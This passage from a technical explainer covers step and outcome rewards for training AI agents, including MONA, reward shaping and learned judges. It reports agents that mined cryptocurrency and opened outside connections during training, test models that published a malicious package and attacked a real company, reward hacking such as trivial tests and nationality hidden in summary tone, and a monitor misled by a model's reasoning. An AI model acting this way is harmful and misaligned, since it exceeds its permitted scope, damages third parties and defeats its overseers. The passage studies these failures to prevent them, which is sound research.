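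The researchers asked their judges the same question and gave them the agent's actions, its reasoning and the final page. The numbers of flagged attempts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Side effects found (of 72) | Attempts flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, final screenshot | 32 | about 230 | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, final page as text | 40 | about 440 | 9.0% |
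| GPT-4o, final page as text | 66 | about 860 | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, final screenshot | 23 | about 350 | 6.6% |
| Flagging every attempt | 72 | 1,106 | 6.5% |

GPT-4o found nearly all the side effects, but only by flagging more than three-quarters of the attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest precision, but about six in seven of its flags were still wrong, and it missed more than half of the side effects.

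The same judge was much better at noticing when an agent repeated itself, with a precision of 82.0% and a recall of 94.5%. Most of the difference in precision arises because repetition was more common than side effects, occurring in just over half of the attempts. On both questions, the judge wrongly flagged roughly a fifth of the attempts that didn't have the problem. The rarity of side effects doesn't explain why the judge found only 44.4% of them. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but recognising a side effect requires knowing what the user would have wanted.

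These figures come from models available in early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The side-effect labels may also be noisy, because the experts had to judge what an action could lead to. Lù and colleagues report how often two annotators agreed, but only for the success labels.

The labels also apply to whole attempts, but a step reward has to identify the harmful click. Harmful clicks are even rarer than attempts that contain one. If each of the 72 attempts contained one harmful click and the average attempt had 15 steps, one step in 230 would be harmful. Only about 1% of the steps flagged by a scorer with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error rates would then be harmful.

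### Checking for damage with a program

A developer who controls the whole system can detect some side effects without a model. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 tasks in which they repaired faults in running business software. Programs run two sets of checks on each repair, and it must pass both. The first set measures whether the service has recovered under continuing traffic. The second restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts, and checks that the agent stayed within its permitted scope and left protected data intact.

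The second set of checks matters because a harmful action can appear to complete the task. For example, an agent that has to clear a backlog of messages can empty the queue by deleting them all. The best configuration passed both sets of checks in 64.3% of attempts. Fu and colleagues also cite work in which coding agents with underspecified instructions overstepped a boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, so side effects may be far more common in some settings than in AgentRewardBench.

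For the refund, the equivalent is comparing the shop's whole database. This needs no learned scorer, but it covers only the systems the developer can inspect. For example, a sent email may leave no trace in the database.

### Unrequested actions during training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on a coding and tool-use agent called ROME, describes side effects in systems that a task's checks would not normally cover. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers on which the agent was training, including traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining and attempts to reach internal network resources. The developers first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across runs. They compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent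 was calling tools and running code.

In one case, an agent opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which could have let someone control the machine remotely. It also used the project's GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in any task or needed to complete one.

The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but their account gives no counts and doesn't identify a reward that encouraged it. The account is therefore not evidence that either step rewards or outcome rewards cause such actions. It does show that an agent can take serious unrequested actions during training without any warning in the training curves. ROME's programming tasks come with unit tests, which check whether the code works but not what else the agent did with the machine. A step scorer that read every command might have detected the outside connection,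 if it had classified the command as unrelated to the task.

The developers responded by building training tasks with hidden security hazards and example solutions that avoid them. For example, a coding task might offer a shortcut that involves modifying a protected system file.

### Real damage in tests

The best-documented cases of agents harming outside systems come from tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it available.

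In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library that most Python programmers install software from. The package ran on 15 real systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched a fictional company's name, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

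Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It revised that view in September 2026 in a longer assessment, which also added a fourth incident. The assessment concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When the researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

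No policy was learning from a reward in these incidents, so they aren't evidence of what step rewards do in training. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, and found no other incidents as severe. It saw some of the same biased reasoning in training runs, but the rate didn't rise during training.

The Mythos 5 incident illustrates the danger of rewarding visible progress. To publish the package, the model needed an account, which required an email address. Each step brought it closer to its goal, so a scorer that measured only progress would probably have approved every step until other people's computers ran the package.

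### Approval without later rewards

In the example with 12 false alarms, the penalty for changing the address failed because the success of the whole attempt cancelled it out. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a method called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), in which later success can't cancel a step's penalty. The optimization is myopic because each step is trained only on its own reward, but the approval is non-myopic because an overseer, either a person or a model, considers how useful the step will be later.

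Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward plus the expected reward from all later steps. MONA leaves out the later rewards, so at step i the policy learns to choose the action a that maximises

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

where sᵢ is the current state, rᴵ is the step's immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. In practice, the training program cuts each attempt into single steps and trains on each one separately. If the overseer disapproves of saving a new address, the later success of the refund adds nothing to offset that.

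MONA mainly targets reward hacking that takes several steps. For example, an agent could save a note reading "refund requested" in the customer's account and later show it to a success judge. Ordinary training would reinforce writing the note because it leads to the judge's later reward. MONA reinforces writing the note only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, with the same rewards in both. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. A model scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 updates of ordinary training, the agent was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote a function that returned the list unchanged. The agent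 trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on hidden tests. (The prompts asked both agents to program badly, so that training had something to improve.)

In the second setting, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4.

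The agent with ordinary training exceeded this limit by describing the same finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other. A monitor designed to penalise any mention of nationality almost never penalised it. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers switched the nationality. The penalty may not have caused the ordinary agent's concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it in the tone of the summary.

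The third setting was a small grid where an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original researchers' released data. With ordinary training, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of games and did what the designers intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

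That result relied on a perfect overseer, which the researchers computed from a policy that already did the task as intended. All three settings also test schemes that look deliberate, such as blocking a camera, rather than accidental side effects. MONA's only protection against a single harmful click is the overseer's judgement.

### The cost in capability

An agent trained with MONA can't learn from a good result that its overseer didn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a mistake until later in the match. The loan agent's lower score is the same kind of performance loss, although in that case the designers wanted it.

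MONA provably finds the best possible policy if the overseer's approval equals the true value of each action's consequences. If the approval instead reflects how well an expert would do after the action, the resulting policy does at least as well as the expert. A web agent's overseer would be much less reliable than either of these overseers, because the value of many clicks becomes clear only later, and MONA would not use later success to correct a wrong judgement.

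Heath tested learned overseers in the grid setting, replacing the perfect overseer with simple models trained to predict whether an action led to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best version produced no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. The agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. It may have avoided hacking only because it had learned too little to do it.

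Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking in those systems, and intended the method for agents whose strategies people can't evaluate.

### Approval and predicted success

A PRM trained to predict success also scores steps by what is likely to follow, but it learns those scores from results. Suppose that editing the address gets the agent past the postcode error, so 70% of refund attempts pass the check with the edit and 60% pass without it. Choudhury's method of averaging over attempts would then label the edit higher than leaving the address alone, even though an overseer who asks whether the customer wanted a new address would label it lower.

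| Method | What determines a step's score | Does later reward reach the step separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhury's PRM | Results of attempts that took the action | No, but the score already includes it |
| Shang and colleagues' step scores | A model's view of the finished attempt | Yes, through the outcome advantage |
| PRO-CUA | A model's view of a proposed action | No |
| MONA | An overseer's view of the action's future usefulness | No |

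Preventing reward hacking depends on both how the step scores are produced and whether later rewards reach each step. In the MONA experiments, the agents with ordinary training received the same step scores but still hacked the reward, because later rewards also reached each step. Removing later rewards doesn't prevent the problem if approval is based on results. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with the loan applications. They had an unchanging copy of the model make the decision from each summary, then used the result as approval for the summary. The agent learned to influence that model through the summary's tone, and nationality again affected the decisions.

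PRO-CUA's training is already structured much like MONA, so a web agent could use MONA without new components. The scorer would have to rate whether an action is acceptable as well as whether it helps with the task.

### When the overseer can be fooled

Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA removes the incentive to prepare a hack for later steps, but the agent still gains by misleading the overseer about the current step. They add that hacking within a single step is more likely if the agent can explain an action before the overseer rates it. In the refund example, an agent that writes "the shop requires the address to match the card" might get approval for an edit the customer never wanted.

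The incidents at Anthropic suggest that this risk is real. Anthropic later tested its monitors on these incidents. Those that examine the model's reasoning after a run caught all the incidents they were tested on except the Mythos 5 one, where the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated and the harm as not real. Mythos 5 was not being trained against these monitors, but a policy that was could learn to repeat the justifications that get past them.

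Hiding the agent's reasoning from the overseer would remove one way for the agent to persuade the overseer, but could also remove context the overseer needs to understand an action. Smaller steps limit the damage from each wrong approval, and Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping every step too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. This is sometimes impossible for a web agent, because a purchase, a deletion or a sent message can take a single click. A developer would need some protection other than the reward for those actions.

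## Training choices that limit exploitation

A developer can train on step rewards without trusting them completely. Some training methods limit how much a policy can gain from a wrong step score. Others keep the scorer accurate as the policy changes, or reduce how hard the policy optimises against it. Most of these methods rely on a check of the final result, which for an agent may itself be a learned judge.

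### Additions that cancel

Clip, Delta and the minimum, the repairs from the mathematical experiments, stop a policy from earning more by writing more steps. Potential-based shaping does the same and comes with a proof. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the step's reward increases by

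F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potential is zero once the attempt has ended. The table applies this to a shortened refund with γ = 1, in which the agent also unticks the bottle and ticks it again.

| Action | Potential before | Potential after | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the order list | 0.1 | 0.3 | +0.2 |
| Open the right order | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |
| Tick the bottle | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
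| Untick the bottle | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Tick the bottle again | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| Submit the request and finish | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |

The additions sum to −0.1 with or without the unticking. Every attempt that starts from the same page gets this total, so only the outcome reward can make one attempt score higher than another. The potential must be zero at the end. Otherwise, an agent could stop after ticking the bottle, keep the potential of 0.8, and receive +0.7 for an unfinished refund.

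Shaping does change the credit for individual steps. The shaping rewards from any step to the end of the attempt sum to minus the potential of the state in which the agent took that step. In an attempt that ticks the bottle but never submits, the opening click gets −0.1 and the failure to submit gets −0.8, whereas GRPO would penalise every step equally. This makes training less noisy, but it doesn't help with tasks on which every attempt fails, because the amount subtracted depends only on the state and so, averaged over many attempts, favours no action over another.

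The developer also has to add the terms in the right place. If GRPO gives a whole attempt one advantage, the shared −0.1 cancels and shaping has no effect. If the developer normalises the additions across a group before summing them, each step loses or gains the same amount, so the total again depends on the attempt's length.

A PRM's scores are not potentials, because they depend on the action the policy has just chosen. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt two shaping methods to PRMs. The simpler one subtracts the attempt's average step score from each of its scores:

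F′ₜ = Fₜ − F̄

Four lines with scores of +1, +1, −1 and +1 average 0.5, and subtracting that average gives +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 and +0.5, which sum to zero. The other method, ADOPS, changes scores only where they would mislead. Let U be the highest PRM total available from some point in a solution. If the final answer is right, ADOPS raises the solution's PRM total from that point to at least U. If the answer is wrong, it keeps the total below U + 1. A right answer also earns an outcome reward of 1, so its combined reward from that point is always higher than a wrong answer's.

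The researchers tested both methods on about 84,000 recorded answers to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject test. Each line of reasoning had a label of +1 or −1. For each question, they found the answers with the highest combined reward.

| Step rewards | Right answers at the top | Right answers below the top | Wrong answers at the top | Wrong answers below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
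| Unmodified | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Average subtracted | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

With unmodified scores, about six in seven right answers earned less than some other answer to the same question. Delta removes most of this problem, but its rewards sum to the first step's score, so a high-scoring first step still raises the total.

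Forbes and colleagues rescored existing answers without training a policy, so the table shows incentives, not how much hacking would occur. Their version of ADOPS also assumes that what the model writes fully determines the next state. This holds for text, but a website can respond to the same click in different ways. Subtracting the average works for any finished attempt.

For agents, the main limitation of shaping is that it is guaranteed to preserve the best policy under the outcome reward, even when that reward is flawed. If a success judge counts an announced refund as a completed one, the agent can still earn the reward after shaping by announcing a refund without requesting it.

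### Paying for effort only with a good answer

A search agent may have to reword a query many times before it finds anything, so a developer might want to reward persistence. The chemistry agents from an earlier section show the risk, since a reward for making the right calls led them to use up their budgets without answering. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, make the reward for effort depend on the answer. A language model compares the agent's answer with a reference answer and gives it a grade y of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Leaving out penalties for malformed or repetitive output, the reward is

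R = 0.9y + min(0.005N, 0.15) · 0.9y

where N is the number of tool calls. The bonus stops growing at 30 calls. A wrong answer earns nothing, however many searches came before it. A fully correct answer earns 0.9 with no calls and 1.035 with 30. The next grade down earns at most 0.776, so extra searching can never make up for a worse answer.

The formula still rewards needless calls in attempts that succeed. When all 16 attempts in a group are fully correct, their rewards may differ only because of the number of calls. The training method divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, so even this small bonus can produce large advantages. Training on such groups pushes the policy to make more calls, up to 30, whether or not the question requires them.

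The trained 9-billion-parameter model beat its starting model by 2.1 to 8.7 percentage points on three search benchmarks. It gave a valid answer in 99.88% of attempts, compared with 87.60% for the starting model, so it did not end up searching without answering, as the chemistry agents did. But Nong and colleagues also changed how the agent handles long inputs, and they didn't train a version with an ungated bonus, so the experiment can't show how much hacking the gate prevented.

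### Penalties from fixed rules

A step reward that can only subtract gives the policy nothing to collect. In Lean4AgenticRL, the method for software repair and command-line work, Wang and colleagues use such a penalty to protect their partly learned stage scores. A program flags a step if the agent does any of the following:

- runs the same command for the third time in a row
- runs a command that does nothing, such as a pause
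- runs a command that only prints fixed text
- runs a script that only prints fixed text
- takes no action at all before the final step
- repeats a command within a stage without having changed anything in between

If r₀ is the step's reward from the outcome and the stage score, its final reward is

r = min(−1, r₀) if a rule flags the step, and r₀ otherwise

In a successful attempt, a step in an approved stage gets a reward of 1.5, and a flag lowers this to −1. In a failed attempt, a flag lowers the reward from −0.8 to −1 if the stage was approved, but changes nothing if the stage was rejected, because the reward is already −1.2. The penalty therefore has the most effect where the judge has approved useless work. It applies only to the groups that use stage scores, and all other groups train on the outcome alone.

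The agent trained without the penalty repeated commands and solved fewer problems. Wang and colleagues saw almost none of the behaviour that the rules describe in the agent trained with the penalty. Counting that behaviour can't reveal exploits the rules don't cover, such as adding a harmless option to a command so that it no longer counts as a repeat. The higher success rate is better evidence that the penalty works, because the software tests that measure it don't use the rules.

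Fixed rules can also punish sensible actions. An agent that waits for a slow server to start would be flagged for doing nothing. A policy can't earn reward by triggering penalties, but it can avoid them by acting less, as the image model did when it stopped using tools. The rule against steps with no action prevents only one way of acting less.

A web agent could have similar rules, such as a penalty for clicking a button a third time when it hasn't changed the page. These rules wouldn't require a reference solution or a judgment on the refund, but they wouldn't address a harmful click that happens only once.

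### A scorer that learns alongside the policy

Retraining in rounds let AgentPRM's policy keep improving after it had exploited each PRM. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes iStar, a method that instead updates its PRM throughout training. An earlier version of the paper called the method online process reward learning.

The scorer is a second language model. At each update, the policy attempts tasks and an outcome check sorts the attempts into better and worse ones. The scorer then learns to make the actions in the better attempts more likely than the policy did, and those in the worse attempts less likely. The reward for action a after history h is

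r(h, a) = β · log(π_φ(a | h) / π_old(a | h))

where π_φ is the scorer, π_old is the policy that produced the attempts, and β sets the scale. If the policy clicked "return items" with probability 0.2 and the scorer gives that click a probability of 0.3, the reward is about 0.41β. If the scorer gives it 0.1, the reward is −0.69β. Nobody has to label any steps. A filler action that is equally common in better and worse attempts should get a reward near zero.

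iStar normalises these rewards over all steps in the group, multiplies them by a weight and adds them to the attempt's outcome advantage. The researchers tested it with models of 7 billion parameters on WebShop, the simulated store, and on VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The basic training method was RLOO, which resembles GRPO but compares each attempt with the average of the others. These are averages over three runs:

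| Training | WebShop success (%) | VisualSokoban success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 14.1 |
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 77.4 | 86.3 |
| GiGPO | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 | 91.7 |

The 9.1-point gain on WebShop is more than twice the 4.1 points that Shang and colleagues got from learned step scores on desktop tasks. It is better evidence for giving each action its own learned credit than anything in the section on long tasks. But GiGPO, which has no learned scorer, came within 2.4 points of that result, and both methods' results varied by about 3 to 4 points between runs.

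How the rewards were combined also mattered. In single runs on WebShop, the success rate was 76.6% with the outcome reward alone and 89.1% with iStar. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing a single advantage gave 81.3%.

In a third test, agents held conversations in which each had a private goal, and GPT-4o graded from 0 to 10 how well they achieved it. One model's grade in difficult conversations rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when it talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These are gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points, or about 2% and 7%, though the paper describes them as gains of 14% and 48%.

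During training, step rewards and outcome rewards rose together while attempts got shorter, so the agent showed no sign of padding its work. However, Liu and colleagues did not train against a frozen version of the scorer, so the benefit of constantly updating it is unknown. The method also needs to compare better and worse attempts, which it can't do on a task the agent always fails.

A flawed success judge could do more harm here than in ordinary training. If the judge accepts attempts that announce a refund but never issue it, the scorer learns from them as good examples. The scorer may then reward the announcement especially highly, because that step distinguishes these attempts from rejected ones.

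### Putting steps and outcomes on one scale

When a failed attempt contains well-scored steps, the step rewards and the outcome reward pull in opposite directions. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reward Normalization for Process-Supervised Non-Verifiable Agentic Tasks*, deal with this in a method called Principle Process Reward. A scorer rates each search step from 0 to 1 against written principles such as relevance and consistency. A rule called ReNorm then combines the score pₜ with the outcome o, which is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise:

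rₜ = pₜ + o − 1

A step with a score of 0.9 earns 0.9 in a successful attempt and −0.1 in a failed one. No step in a failed attempt can earn a positive reward, so a policy can't gain reward from searches that look good but lead to a wrong answer.

ReNorm doesn't remove the incentive to add steps. If a policy succeeds with probability s, a filler step with score p receives an average reward of p + s − 1, provided the filler doesn't affect the result. At a success rate of 50%, a filler step with a score of 0.7 receives +0.2 on average. This did not cause visible padding in the experiments, where the agent settled on one search per question. Needless searches may have scored too low to increase the total reward.

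The researchers compared ReNorm with other ways of combining the same kinds of reward, using a model with 3 billion parameters.

| Combination | Average accuracy on three sets of questions (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw step scores, with the outcome at the end | 38.4 |
| Step scores scaled to the size of the outcome reward | 43.6 |
| All step scores added to the outcome reward | 44.6 |
| ReNorm | 49.1 |

The scorer mattered at least as much as the formula. Removing the written principles lowered accuracy to 35.5%. On a separate test of step judgements, the trained scorer was right only 61.3% of the time, barely better than the 59.0% for Qwen3-8B, the general model it was built from. But the two scorers led to a larger difference in training. Across seven sets of questions, a policy with 7 billion parameters averaged 40.0% when trained with the trained scorer, 34.9% with Qwen3-8B, and 37.6% with Search-R1,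 a method that rewards only the answer. One reason may be that Qwen3-8B often failed to produce a usable score, while the trained scorer almost always produced one.

ReNorm is strict because it relies on exact matching, and it would be less strict with an agent's success judge. Each time the judge wrongly marks an attempt as successful, the reward for every step in that attempt rises by 1, so a mistaken click with a score of 0.3 would receive a reward of +0.3 instead of −0.7.

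### Watching a second measurement

A developer can also accept that hacking may occur and try to notice it early, which requires a measure of success that is not used in the reward. Wan and colleagues had such a measure in OSWorld's rules. A developer who plotted the results from those rules beside CUAJudge's verdicts could have stopped that run when the two diverged.

The reward and the separate check can rise at different times. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the step scores rose quickly and the outcome reward rose later. A gap between the reward and the check is more worrying if it keeps growing, and a fall in the check is a reason to stop training regardless of the reward.

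Performance can fall this way even without learned rewards. Wang and colleagues also trained a model on software repair using only an outcome reward and tested it on SWE-Bench-Verified during training. The model improved for 15 updates but was back near its starting level by update 20. A developer who tested only at the end of the 30 updates would have missed the best version.

The checks have to be frequent, because hacking can spread quickly. One of the mathematical policies trained with PURE learned to repeat itself within five updates. Each check also has to cover enough attempts. If people label 100 attempts and half succeed, the measured success rate has a standard error of 5 points. That would be small enough to notice a divergence as large as CUAJudge's 25 points, but not one as small as SeekJudge's 4 points.

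The second measurement should come from a different kind of evidence, such as database records or a person's judgment. Choudhury's extra PRMs, trained on the same policy's attempts, all gave higher scores as the policy got worse. Even a good check only limits the damage, because the developer can go back to an earlier version of the policy but still has to repair the reward before training can continue.

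### Ranking actions after training

If the policy never trains on a PRM's scores, it can't learn to exploit them. *PRInTS* (Lee, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses a PRM only at inference. The agent proposes four next steps, such as different searches, and the PRM picks the one to carry out.

To train the PRM, the researchers had a model continue each attempt M times from before and after a step. The step's label is

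gₜ = (mₜ − mₜ₋₁) · M/2

where mₜ is the share of continuations after the step that reach the right answer, and mₜ₋₁ is the share before it. With eight continuations, a search that raises the number of right answers from two to five gets a label of 1.5. One that changes nothing gets 0, even if the agent was already likely to succeed. The PRM also keeps a running summary of the attempt, which it reads in place of the full record. On two benchmarks, using the summary gave an average accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 39.5% for the full record.

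This 4-billion-parameter PRM improved three models' accuracy on search tasks by choosing their steps, without changing the models themselves. Qwen3-32B's average accuracy rose from 29.5% to 38.8%, and that of a model already specialised in research rose from 62.9% to 66.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on one of the benchmarks rose from 40.0% to 44.0%.

Choosing the highest-scoring proposal still favors steps that the PRM overrates. Suppose 5% of proposals are useless steps that the PRM rates above everything else. The chance that at least one of them is available is 19% with four proposals, 34% with eight and 56% with 16. Sampling more proposals therefore raises the risk of choosing a useless step, even though it also provides more good ones.

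Lee and colleagues found that accuracy on one set of questions rose by 2.5, 3.8 and 8.9 points with two, four and eight proposals, but declined at 16. The PRM had begun to score steps that looked informative above proposals that already gave the right answer, so the agent kept searching until it ran out of steps. The trailer-editing agents failed in much the same way after training on their judge's scores. With Lee and colleagues' agent, the developer can fix the problem by going back to eight proposals, but a policy that has learned the habit needs further training. Lee and colleagues left training on the PRM's scores to future work.

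### Which measures need a reliable verdict

Better estimates of step credit can't make up for a bad verdict on the result. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, trained search agents with a method that corrects its own step scores. A model predicts a credit d for every decision. For a random sample of decisions, the training program restores the tools to their earlier state, runs both the chosen action and an alternative, and lets the same policy finish each attempt. If D is the difference between the two results and q is the probability of selecting that decision for a replay, the credit becomes

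d + (D − d)/q

Decisions without a replay keep the credit d. Averaged over the random selection, the errors in the predictions cancel out.

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several linked facts, the trained agent answered correctly with complete evidence 36.8% of the time, compared with 33.0% for a method that had the same access to replays but lacked the correction. When Meng and colleagues corrupted 20% of the verdicts, the figures fell to 30.2% and 30.1%, so the advantage almost disappeared. The correction treats D as the truth and can't detect a wrong verdict. It also requires tools that the developer can restore exactly, which rules out most live websites.

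The other measures depend on the verdict to different degrees:

| Measure | When it needs a verdict on success | What happens if a judge accepts a failed refund |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Every attempt | The failed refund still counts as a success |
| Effort bonus tied to the answer | Every attempt | The agent earns the bonus as well |
| Fixed-rule penalties | Never | The penalties stay the same |
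| Scorer updated with the policy | Every update | The scorer learns to reward the steps that misled the judge |
| ReNorm | Every attempt | Every step's reward rises by 1 |
| Separate check | A sample of attempts | The developer can notice, if the check doesn't share the judge's flaw |
| Ranking after training | Only while training the PRM | The PRM may prefer misleading steps, but the policy doesn't learn from them |

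All of these measures are available on a simulated shop, where a program can inspect the database. On a live shop, a developer can still use fixed rules, have people check a sample of attempts, and rank actions with a PRM trained elsewhere. None of these gives the training algorithm a record of which refunds succeeded, so the outcome reward would still have to come from a success judge. The developer would then rely mainly on the attempts people had checked to find out when the policy had started to exploit the judge.

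## What developers report using to train agents

Most developers who gave up learned step rewards for mathematics have not reported using them for agents. They do report using language models to judge results, often against written criteria. When they score part of an attempt, they usually use a fixed rule.

### From Kimi Researcher to K2-Horizon

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Researcher* describes a search agent that learned from outcome rewards. In a correct attempt with T steps, step i earns

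r · γ^(T − i)

where r is the outcome reward. With γ = 0.95, for example, the first click of a 12-step refund would earn 0.57 and the first click of a 24-step refund only 0.31, so the agent has a reason to finish quickly. Every step gets its own reward, but the formula considers only the step's position. Opening the wrong order in step 4 would earn more than opening the account page in step 1.

*Kimi K2* (2025) covers a later, general model from the same company. In reinforcement learning on software tasks, unit tests determined success. For other tool use, the developers simulated the tools and had a model judge each attempt against a list that included checkpoints and expected patterns of tool use. This is close to judging steps, but the developers used the judgments only to select attempts for the policy to imitate before reinforcement learning began, so the policy could not adapt to the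 judge over many updates.

For one of its learned rewards, *Kimi K2* uses a judge model to check each sentence of a response for factual claims that the available evidence doesn't support. The training formula uses only one reward per response, so the sentence verdicts are probably combined into a single score.

For Kimi K2.5, the developers used rule-based outcome rewards on agent tasks with checkable solutions, and added models that grade finer qualities such as relevance and level of detail. The model also learned to coordinate sub-agents, with the reward

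λ₁ · (sub-agents started) + λ₂ · (share of subtasks finished) + (task result)

The first term discourages the coordinator from doing everything itself. The second is meant to prevent the useless sub-agents mentioned earlier, although a coordinator could still hand out trivial subtasks. Once the weights on both terms have fallen to zero, the reward depends only on the task result. The developers kept the sub-agents fixed and trained only the coordinator, so they did not have to determine which sub-agent deserved credit.

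*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *K2-Horizon* (2026) cover more recent training. *DeepSeek-V4* comes from the company that argued against learned rewards in *DeepSeek-R1*. *K2-Horizon* comes from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and is unrelated to Kimi K2.

| Training | Agent tasks | What decides success | What is scored below the whole attempt | Safeguards described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
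| Moonshot AI's search agent | Web research | Outcome reward on questions with known answers | Every step, by a formula based on its position | Removing ambiguous and incorrect questions |
| *Kimi K2* | Software repair; simulated tool use (imitation only) | Unit tests; a model with written criteria | Sentences, by a model that checks factual support | A check for false claims of compliance; criteria aimed at hacking |
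| Kimi K2.5 | Coding, search, coordinating sub-agents | Rules where possible, plus models with written criteria | Sub-agents started and subtasks finished | Several sets of criteria; bonuses reduced to zero |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | More than ten specialist models, including one for coding | Rules or tests; otherwise the policy itself, with written criteria | Every token, by comparison with a specialist | Training the judge together with the policy |
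| *K2-Horizon*, search | Questions that need several searches | A model with a reference answer | Invalid or repeated tool calls, by rule | Varying the tools' names and descriptions |
| *K2-Horizon*, tool use | Personal and business software | A program that checks the final database, plus a model | Invalid or repeated tool calls, by rule | Keeping penalties to successful attempts |
| *K2-Horizon*, knowledge work | Producing files in a sandbox | A model that checks the files against written criteria | Invalid or repeated tool calls, by rule | Varying the tools' names and the prompts |

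None of these descriptions includes a PRM that scores an agent's individual actions during reinforcement learning. But several developers have used learned outcome rewards, as ByteDance did for UI-TARS-2, although *DeepSeek-R1* had objected to those as well.

### Penalties for bad tool calls

*K2-Horizon* gives unusually detailed figures on the effects of its rewards. The developers trained separate experts for five kinds of work and merged them into one model with 375 billion parameters. For the three agent experts, a program lowers the reward for attempts containing tool calls that are malformed, repeated or addressed to tools that don't exist. In search and tool use, only successful attempts lose reward this way. A correct search answer with a penalty of 0.3 still earns 0.7, more than a wrong answer earns.

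The program identifies the faulty call, but GRPO spreads the penalty over the whole attempt. Still, in knowledge work, the share of attempts with an invalid call fell from 32.2% to 0.1%, with almost all of the drop in the first 30 updates. The error was common and a program could recognise it, so the policy soon learned to avoid it from comparisons of whole attempts.

The penalties also made progress look faster than it was. The knowledge-work reward after penalties rose 21.3 points, from 58.9% to 80.2%, while the task score before penalties rose only 11.0 points, from 69.3% to 80.3%. So about half of the apparent improvement came from avoiding penalties. A developer who combines outcome and step rewards in one training curve can't see this difference.

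The search expert's average score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but that average excludes attempts that exceeded the length limit, whose share grew from 14.3% to 22.4%. If those attempts count as failures, the score barely changes, from 47.6% to 47.9%. The training method doesn't update the policy on overlong attempts, so they never receive a negative advantage. Cursor's agent exploited a similar gap when Cursor discarded attempts with invalid tool calls. The lack of a penalty may have contributed to the growth in overlong attempts, though the search expert also retrieved more text per attempt as training went on. On BrowseComp, a separate search benchmark, its score improved from 59.2% to 62.5%.

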